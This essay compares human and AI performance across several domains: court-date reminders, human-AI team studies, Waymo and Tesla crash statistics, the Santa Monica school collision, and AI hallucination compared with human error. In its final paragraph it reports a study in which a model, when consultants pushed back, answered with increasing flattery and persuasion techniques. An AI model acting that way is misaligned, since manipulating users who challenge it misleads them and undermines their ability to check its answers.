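Most of this research on bail assumes that some defendants will miss court and compares how well people and algorithms predict which ones. But some defendants miss court because they forget the date. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The researchers randomly assigned 5,709 clients to get text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date, or to get none. Judges issued an arrest warrant at the first court date for 12.1 percent of clients without reminders and 9.7 percent of those with them. The share who went to jail over a missed date was 6.2 percent without reminders and 4.8 percent with them. The messages cost about 60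 cents per case.

*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) reports a similar effect in New York City, where clearer summons forms and text reminders cut missed court dates by 13 to 21 percent. The people in that study had received summonses for minor offences, so those percentages can't be compared directly with Kleinberg's 24.7 percent. A court could use both reminders and an algorithm. But an official who asked only whether an algorithm predicts better than a judge could spend a lot of money on prediction without ever considering text reminders.

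The clinic has also overlooked options, such as having the developer add a rule that sends every message mentioning chest pain straight to a doctor. If that left the error rate at 4 percent but cut the average harm per error to 6 days, the expected harm would be 0.24 days per message, less than the nurses' 0.30. The manager would then have been right to reject the version she tested, but not to rule out the system for good.

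The clinic can handle some of the messages without AI. Patients who want a repeat prescription could tick a box on a form, and an ordinary program would send the form to the pharmacy every time. Neither a nurse nor a language model would have to guess what the patient wants.

Sometimes the best option is to leave the task undone. If nobody reads a company's weekly summary of its meetings, it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine writes it more accurately. Grove and Meehl make the related point that doing nothing is a form of action in treatment too, so a clinician should try to predict its results along with those of the other options.

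The manager only needs to consider options she could get by the time she needs them, at a price she can pay. If she compared the system only with imaginary alternatives, its defender could fairly complain of Demsetz's nirvana approach. A better version that the developer promises for next year does not help her this month, although it is a good reason to sign a short contract.

### People working with AI

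Many people prefer a third option, in which the system makes a suggestion and a person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this idea by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without it, which would put the average person with AI ahead of roughly three-quarters of people working alone. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. On average, then, the experimenters would have got better results by finding out whether the person or the AI was better and using that one alone.

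The average conceals two opposite patterns, which show up in a pair of tasks from one of the studies. The AI was equally accurate on both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone. With the hotel reviews, people improved a lot with the AI's help, but would have done even better by always following its suggestions. Across all the experiments, combining the two brought gains when people were better at the task than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. That is plausible, and it would also explain why most of the bail judges' overrides were so poor.

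A company that tested its staff on the hotel reviews with and without AI, but did not test the AI alone, would report a gain of 14 percentage points. It would not know that the AI's results were 4 points better without staff involvement.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since covered generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce text or images. They used AI agents to find studies and extract the numbers, and checked only small samples by hand. The agents collected from 420 papers 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers did not measure how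 the AI did without a person.

The type of task matters too. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, while tasks such as writing or drawing showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, though the researchers warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. Dividing the work is at least worth trying in the clinic. The system could sort the plain cases and pass anything ambiguous to a nurse, instead of having a nurse approve thousands of its decisions. The designer Don Norman, quoted in *Getting the right human-machine mix* (Collins, 2017), points out that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then reacting at the right moment.

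### When nobody else would do it

Public defenders in the United States often have far more work than they can do, and some in Louisiana have had as many as 1,000 clients. Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in public defence (*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, 2025). Almost all were eager to use AI to get through the evidence, which now includes hours of video from police cameras. One described receiving 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of them unrelated to the crime. Several said they often cannot go through everything.

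Cheong and colleagues argue that this problem "should not be reduced to a binary choice between human and machine fallibility". They would rather ask which errors a defender can tolerate and how to control them. They propose designing systems in which AI reduces the mistakes people make when tired and gives lawyers more time for strategy and for their clients. They acknowledge that this is hard, because all the interviewees wanted people to verify what the AI produces, and checking whether a system has missed anything in 200 hours of video means watching all of it.

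An office has more options than a tired lawyer or an unsupervised machine, but it still has to compare how those options perform to choose one. Suppose a lawyer has 200 hours of video and ten hours to spend on it. A system that finds 60 percent of the important moments could be a great help, even though missing 40 percent sounds dreadful. The office should compare it with what the lawyer would find in ten hours without it. That would probably be more than the 5 percent expected from watching ten hours at random, because police reports give some idea of where to look. The lawyer should also keep an hour or two to search where the system found nothing, in case it missed something.

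The same argument comes up in medicine, where defenders of health chatbots point to patients who cannot see a doctor. For these patients, a comparison with doctors is irrelevant, and a chatbot much worse than a doctor may still help them, but it can also harm them. Suppose that 1,000 people in a remote district feel ill and 50 of them have something serious. Without any advice, 30 of the 50 are worried enough to get to a hospital in time. Now suppose that everyone follows a chatbot's advice instead. It correctly tells the other 950 to stay at home, but it sends only 25 of the 50 to hospital and wrongly reassures the other 25. Its advice is right 97.5 percent of the time, yet five more people miss treatment than would have without it.

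So somebody has to test whether the chatbot is better than nothing, and the fair test compares people who have it with people who don't. Researchers could give the chatbot to a random half of the people in such a district and compare the health of the two halves some months later. They would learn little by asking users whether they had recovered, because most people recover from most illnesses anyway.

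If the chatbot passed, that would justify offering it to people in the same position, but not giving it to patients who already have a doctor or closing a clinic elsewhere. If a nurse later started answering the telephone in the district, the researchers would have to run a new trial comparing the chatbot with her.

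## What does a careful comparison look like in the case of self-driving cars?

Driving is much better documented than the clinic's messages, where the manager had to run her own test because nobody counts the ones that nurses misplace. Police in the United States have recorded crashes for decades, and government agencies estimate how far people drive. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Researchers can therefore compare people and machines doing the same job in the same cities, over far more miles than any experiment could cover.

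Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a company belonging to Google's parent, Alphabet. It runs robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. (A puzzled car can ask a person in a remote office for advice.)

### How to build a crash rate

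A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. There are several ways to count crashes, so researchers have to count them the same way for human drivers and self-driving cars.

A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars collide after each has driven 100 miles, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in a crash after only 100. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would understate the human rate by more than 40 percent.

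The next decision is how bad a crash has to be to count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, faced this problem when it compared robotaxis with people. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until 2025 a robotaxi company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those crashes either. Around half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported.

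The IIHS researchers went through 736 reported crashes of self-driving cars and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of them. Counting all 736 would have made the cars' crash rate look four and a half times as high.

Waymo instead compares only crashes above some level of severity, such as those in which somebody was hurt, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that police never hear about. This gives a rate of 3.91 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.71 for Waymo, which is 82 percent lower. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7, and Waymo's would still be about 73 percent lower.

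Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it finds 82 percent fewer of those too. Robotaxis often drive empty, which might partly explain why they hurt fewer people. It wouldn't explain the airbag figure, because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the back seat.

Crash rates differ greatly between cities. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A company whose cars drove only in Phoenix, exactly as safely as people there, could therefore advertise 72 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by comparing itself with San Francisco. Waymo uses local figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little.

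Some driving conditions are harder to match. People crash more per mile late at night, but the mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot compare its night driving with human night driving. None of its cities gets much snow, so we can't tell from the results how the cars would do in a Chicago winter.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better safety equipment, but this evidently explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than recent models driven by humans.

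### Waymo's record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published analysis and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers, most of whom work for Waymo, sorted crashes into 11 types. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or only a single vehicle were also significantly rarer. The researchers found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse, although some types were too rare to say much about.

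Waymo has since published figures for nearly four times as many miles. These are some of the injury crashes up to March 2026, next to the number it would expect from human drivers:

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
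| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |
| Motorcycle | 38 | 6 | −84% |

Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of people's, even though Waymo has fewer of them per mile. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates for other kinds of injury crashes are even further below people's. A critic could make the share sound alarming by quoting it alone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses such shares to compare self-driving cars with people. This works for companies that don't publish their mileage, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

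Crashes that cause serious injuries are rare enough for luck to affect the comparison. Waymo's rates imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 50, a reduction of 94 percent. But with so few crashes, the count could easily have been one or seven by chance. If we allow for this and treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent.

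Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death. These figures are from its newest release, which covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026.

A company has an interest in such results, so it helps that IIHS did its own analysis. It covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same cities. IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

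The two analyses look further apart in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes and IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes that a person would report. But the IIHS figure includes crashes that hurt nobody. In Austin, IIHS found 4 percent more crashes than people have, but the sample was small. The IIHS analysis is independent, but it had to rely on the companies' crash reports and Waymo's own mileage data.

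Most of the favorable evidence is about Waymo alone. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, another robotaxi company, and ten for Zoox, but neither had published how far its cars drove. Ten crashes would be excellent over 50 million miles but terrible over one million. Someone who says "self-driving cars are safer than people" is extending Waymo's record to companies whose crash rates outsiders can't calculate.

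### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla has long advertised an even bigger advantage on much weaker evidence. Its Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In its 2025 safety reports, Tesla claimed more than six million miles per crash with Autopilot on, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver.

Drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. This difference alone can make a system that prevents no crashes look safer than a human driver. Suppose people crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on city streets, and that a driving aid has no effect on either rate. If 90 percent of the miles driven with the aid are on freeways, compared with 40 percent of the miles driven without it, drivers will have 1.2 crashes per million miles with the aid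 and 2.2 without it. The aid will seem to prevent 45 percent of crashes.

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's crash figures for differences in road type. Tesla had reported 43 percent fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than in Teslas using only the ordinary safety features. After Goodall's adjustment, the difference fell to 10 percent.

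Goodall also looked at drivers' ages. Young drivers crash most, and few of them own Teslas. He estimated that Tesla's reported crash rates would be 11 percent higher if its drivers had the same ages as the general public. He could not compare Autopilot with the public directly, because Tesla did not make clear in its reports how severe a crash had to be to count.

Even a perfectly matched figure for Autopilot would measure a person and a machine working together. If Autopilot drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the mile still counts as safe. Waymo's figures come from cars with no driver to catch their mistakes, so they are much better evidence of what the machine can do.

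Tesla's newer software, Full Self-Driving, also needs a human supervisor despite its name. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and decided that the software made driving safe enough to halve its rates. An insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, so this decision is some evidence of safety, though Lemonade may also have wanted to attract Tesla owners.

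### How many miles without a death?

Crashes that kill someone are much rarer than crashes that hurt someone, so researchers need many more miles of driving to measure them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) adds that the bigger the difference between the human and self-driving crash rates, the fewer miles it takes to show it.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out the distance for deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. They started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Imagine a fleet that is exactly that dangerous. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate of r per mile, the probability that the fleet drives n miles without any is

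e^(−rn).

To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet is safer than this, it has to drive so far without a death that an average fleet would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same. That distance is

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. In 2016 that distance seemed out of reach for a test fleet.

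Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. Earlier that year it reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so it almost certainly passed 275 million in July. If it kept up that pace, its total reached about 360 million by early December.

But the formula applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Hardly anyone would blame the Waymo, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, and Waymo's own statistics don't account for fault either. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to nearly 580 million. If we exclude deaths that the robotaxi did nothing to cause, we must also exclude the equivalent deaths from the human rate, which would then no longer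 be 1.09.

The national death rate covers all roads, including fast rural highways, while Waymo has mostly driven on city streets. A careful comparison would use deaths on the same streets, as Waymo does for injuries. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes but says it has not yet driven far enough to report a meaningful result for fatal crashes alone.

Waymo's cars very likely prevent deaths. They have about 95 percent fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone than human drivers do, and the violent crashes that kill people are the same kind that seriously injure them. But this is an inference from injuries, and nobody has yet shown it by counting deaths. Counting would take much longer for a fleet only slightly safer than people. A fleet with 20 percent fewer deaths would have to drive on the order of ten billion miles to show the difference reliably.

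### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It then turned the corner and hit a nine-year-old who was hurrying across the road between stopped cars. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published five days later, reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. According to Waymo's computer model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The company called this "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver".

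The energy of an impact depends on the square of the speed, so a car moving at 6 miles per hour hits with less than a fifth of the energy it would have at 14. If the model is right, the car's fast reaction may have spared the child a serious injury. The imaginary driver is also a higher standard than the average driver, since real drivers sometimes look at their phones.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, confirms that the car was going 17 miles per hour but doesn't give its speed at impact. The speed limit there was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 had ended about 40 feet earlier.

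Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo compared its car with the wrong kind of human driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that Waymo's model starts when the child comes into view and leaves out how the driver should have been behaving before that. He says a careful driver would have expected a child to step out from between cars during morning dropoff at a school, and would have slowed down. He also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

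Waymo's own figures support him. When two cars brake equally hard over the same distance, the square of their speed falls by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so if the Waymo had still been going 15, the limit that had applied just before, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached the child.

The attentive human in Waymo's model, who slows only from 17 to 14, takes off 93. That is enough to stop a car doing 9. So a person creeping past the school at 9 miles per hour would have avoided a collision that the machine, with its better reflexes, did not. (This assumes that the child appears at the same distance from the car each time. It also ignores the fact that a slower car covers less ground before the brakes come on, which would help both drivers.)

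Researchers could stand on the street with a speed gun to find out whether careful people really drive that slowly there. If most parents went past at 20, Waymo could fairly say its car was more cautious than they were, though that wouldn't prove the parents were being careful enough.

NHTSA is asking Koopman's question too. Its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opened on 28 January to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with a crossing guard and other children nearby. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged. NHTSA had announced no outcome when Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the investigation on 9 November.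 The safety board was still looking for the probable cause when it released its preliminary report in March.

### Why a good average doesn't answer every complaint

Waymo's defenders can point out that one collision, however it happened, hardly changes a record of more than 200 million miles. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, welcomed the IIHS study as a reason to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". He has a point, because a news programme can't show the hundreds of crashes that didn't happen.

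Koopman thinks people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He admits this isn't ideal "on a purely utilitarian basis", but expects society to insist on it. He also thinks Waymo overstates its safety record, and that it will take years to learn the overall effect of large numbers of robotaxis.

The large sample is the right evidence for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, at least if the alternative is ordinary human driving, and on that comparison Waymo's record strongly favors robotaxis. But whether a particular car drove carelessly past a school depends on what that car did on that street. We judge people the same way. A driver who hits a child outside a school can't show that he was careful that day by pointing to thirty years without an accident.

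An average can also hide an error that recurs in one situation. In the United States, other drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and a stop sign to let children on or off. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past buses doing this. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix, which it said it had already installed by mid-November. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now examining why most of the known violations came after the fix.

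Waymo answered that none of these cars had hit anyone and that it was confident it was safer around school buses than people are. Koopman replies that the available data suggest Waymo may be about ten times worse. If he is right, Waymo could have 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall and still be more dangerous than people in one situation where the victims would be children. Neither the overall figure nor the fact that people also pass school buses can settle this. NHTSA wants Waymo to fix the software, so the relevant comparison is between Waymo's cars as they are and the same cars with software that stops for school buses.

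### Careful and competent drivers

British law sets a stricter standard than the average human driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for approving self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

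The wording is close to Britain's existing test for human drivers, who are guilty of careless driving when they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. A motorist caught texting can't escape conviction by showing that most people on that road were texting too. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts Koopman's version of the standard with the always-attentive driver in Waymo's model: both drivers are sober and awake, but only Koopman's slows down before the child appears.

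Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. We can still get some idea of how much the stricter standard might matter. Suppose that drunk, exhausted, distracted or reckless people drive 10 percent of the miles and have 40 percent of the injury crashes. Everyone else has 60 percent of the crashes in 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. Waymo's rate is 18 percent of the average, which would still be 73 percent lower than the better drivers' rate. Those drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to beat Waymo.

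Waymo would probably do well against careful drivers on average. The Act doesn't say whether that is enough or whether a vehicle must also be careful in each kind of situation, such as a street full of children. The ministers who write the principles will have to decide. If they accept averages alone, a fleet could pass despite a habit like driving past school buses. If they require more, testers will need to put the cars in such situations and watch what they do before anything goes wrong.

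The requirement that roads become safer raises a different problem, because meeting it depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi makes the road safer if it replaces a tired driver, but if it replaces a bus ride, it adds a car that has some chance of crashing however well it drives.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can take effect. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilot services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

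## If a machine and a person err equally often, are their errors equally bad?

At a developer event in May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, answered a question about hallucination. He said that it depends on how you measure it, but he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) also reports that he said in a Paris talk that people confidently say wrong things "a lot".

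"Less" refers to the error rate. "More surprising" refers to the error profile, meaning which mistakes a person or machine makes, on which cases, and with what warning signs. A person and a machine with the same error rate can have different error profiles, which can make one much safer to rely on than the other.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Amodei cited internal tests in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes. But a quiz that doesn't let people skip questions exaggerates how often they hallucinate. A contestant who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso may say "Lagos" without believing it, though at home she would say she had no idea. Amodei also conceded that models still make mistakes in open-ended work. Anthropic's lawyers had recently apologised for a false citation that Claude had put into a court filing.

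Models seem to do better than people on popular misconceptions. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) covers myths such as the idea that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained, or that handwriting reveals personality. The models' training data probably included both the myths and articles debunking them, while many people have heard only the myths.

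*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries of 100 real hospital stays, each summarized once by a doctor and once by a language model. Twenty-two senior doctors in San Francisco reviewed the summaries without knowing which were which. The model's summaries had 2.91 errors on average and the doctors' had 1.82, counting omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the average error scored 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the doctors. The model made 60 percent more errors, but they were about as harmful on average as the doctors' errors. The researchers did the analysis in July 2024, and newer models may well make fewer errors.

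In April 2025 a Dutch hospital ran a similar test with 292 pairs of summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the two kinds got similar scores for correctness, but that both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3 percent of the model's. Some of that distrust may have been about missing information, since the model's summaries were also less complete.

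Models do much worse when asked about something that doesn't exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". They discarded any name that appeared in a huge collection of text, then counted how often models answered questions about the rest as if the names were real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong about 3 percent of the time when asked whether an invented technical term existed, but it supplied a meaning 35 percent of the time when asked what the term meant.

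Jung and Gonen didn't test people, but most people would presumably say they had never heard of entermolecule chemistry. So Amodei's claim may hold for well-known facts but not for obscure ones. A single hallucination rate for AI or humans depends heavily on which questions researchers ask.

### Different causes

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that people's false statements and a model's can look alike but have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember, speak without thinking, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. Language models have no financial motive to lie and don't take drugs. In his view, the same word-predicting process produces everything they write, true or false.

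A different cause doesn't by itself make an error worse. A reader who searches for a nonexistent article wastes the same amount of time whether a professor misremembered it or a chatbot made it up. But the cause can affect where errors occur and what will prevent them. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, points out that common remedies for misinformation, such as reminding people to think about accuracy before they share something, are based on the assumption that falsehoods come from people with beliefs and motives.

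Some of Marcus's claims about models are now out of date. He wrote that models "NEVER fact-check what they say", but chatbots now often search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching frequently helps chatbots recognise that something doesn't exist, probably because the search finds nothing. They add that it works less well for rare terms that do return a few results, and that some hospitals and government offices can't allow it for privacy or security reasons.

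Marcus's further claim that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood" is too strong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro usually rejected an invented term when asked directly whether it existed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't. But when models predicted the results of scientific experiments for *SciPredict* (2026), their stated confidence was no guide to whether they were right. Models evidently have some information about their own reliability, but it doesn't always show up in their answers.

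Two of his other claims still hold. One is that nothing in a language model guarantees that its inferences are correct, though the same is true of people. The other is that models would make some errors even with perfect training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, supports this with mathematical lower bounds on their error rates.

### Shameless guesses

Alexander, who had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, thinks the causes are less different than Marcus does. His *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares a model to a student taking a test. When Alexander didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question at school, he guessed, because a wrong answer scored no lower than a blank one. By the same logic, he should have written "Thomas Edison" whenever a history test asked who had invented something. He could even have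 made up an essay on the cotton gin and cited an invented historian. He never did, because the tiny chance of a better mark wasn't worth the embarrassment. A model has no shame, he argues, and it has had trillions of chances in training to learn that guessing is rewarded.

If a test gives one point for a right answer and takes nothing off for a wrong one, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If it takes off c points for a wrong answer, guessing raises a student's expected score only when the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c). One of Alexander's readers sets zoology exams that take off 0.3 points for a wrong answer, so students should guess only if they are at least 23 percent sure. To make them leave a question blank unless they were 90 percent sure, the examiner would have to take off nine points for every wrong answer.

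Other readers at Astral Codex Ten objected that training does punish wrong guesses. While a model is learning to predict text, it is penalized more when it gave less probability to the fragment that came next, which rewards probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. After "I went out with my friend Mr.", a well-trained model spreads probability over thousands of surnames. But the program has to pick one to write the sentence, and "Mr. Smith" looks as definite to a reader as a name the model was sure of. Alexander's comparison fits later stages of training better, where developers often score whole answers as right or wrong.

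Alexander was answering people who take hallucinations as proof that a model has no idea what is going on. His memories of school are quite a good counterexample, but they are less reassuring to someone who has to use the answers. He could remember only one classmate who had ever bluffed this way, during a twelfth-grade presentation, and it was so embarrassing that he has never forgotten it. Shame stops most people from inventing historians, and teachers rely on that when they decide what to check.

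### Safeguards for human mistakes

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think many other safeguards also rely on how people tend to err. They observe that people mostly make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to being bad at calculus. To guard against such mistakes, casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams write on the limb they are about to operate on, and hospitals count the instruments afterwards.

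According to Schneier and Sanders, language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, evenly across all subjects, and with full confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. If you ask it for business advice, you have to check that it gets even basic things right, such as what money is.

If they are right, the same number of errors can be much harder to catch. Suppose a clerk and an AI system each enter 1,000 invoices and each make 20 mistakes. The clerk finds foreign currencies confusing, so 16 of her mistakes are among the 100 foreign invoices. The system's mistakes are spread evenly. An accountant has time to check 100 invoices, and naturally picks the foreign ones:

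| Who enters the invoices | Mistakes | Mistakes the accountant finds | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| AI system | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The system and the clerk both have an error rate of 2 percent before the check, but afterwards the system's rate is more than four times the clerk's. The harm each mistake does would also matter, as with the clinic's messages.

The claim that models' mistakes are spread evenly is wrong, or at least exaggerated. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports that 163 of 400 real chatbot conversations (41 percent) contained a hallucination. The rate was 60 percent both for conversations about maths and numbers and for those about dates and times. Jung and Gonen describe it as well established that models make things up most often about subjects that were rare in their training data, which sounds a lot like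 the edge of a person's knowledge. An accountant who knew where a system's errors cluster could focus their checks there.

A model's weak spots are not always where a person would look. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models solving word puzzles missed "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, though people found these words easy and the models certainly had them in their vocabulary. Models can also succeed where people fail. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5 percent of the puzzles on which all three human answers were wrong.

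On other tasks, researchers have found anything from a fair match to no match between what people find hard and what models get wrong. In *SciPredict*, experts' ratings of how hard an experiment would be to predict were a good guide to the models' accuracy, and a better guide than the models' own ratings. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looked at the marking of pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between the questions on which human markers disagreed and those that models marked badly. Some of the models' trouble came from children's spelling, which people read without much effort.

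*Edustories* (2026) reports a rare case of nearly equal error rates. Educational experts and language models read accounts of real classroom problems and predicted how well the teacher's response had worked. The best model was right 58 percent of the time, about the same as the weaker experts. But the experts were much better at recognising lasting success, which the models tended to confuse with short-lived success. A school that wants lasting results should therefore prefer the expert, even when overall accuracy is about the same.

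Different mistakes can also be an advantage, because a person and a model that err on different cases can each catch some of the other's errors. *Edustories* suggests using models to assist experts for this reason. Two people with the same training may overlook the same things.

The last issue is how people and models show doubt. Asking a colleague "Are you sure?" often helps, although people can be confidently wrong too, as Amodei said. In a Harvard study described by Axios, management consultants challenged a model's answers when they believed those answers were wrong. The more they pushed back, the more its replies used flattery and other techniques to persuade them. Even when a model admits ignorance, its answer needs checking. Jung and Gonen examined 64 answers in which models had properly declined to describe an invented thing, and 11 of them contained some other false claim.

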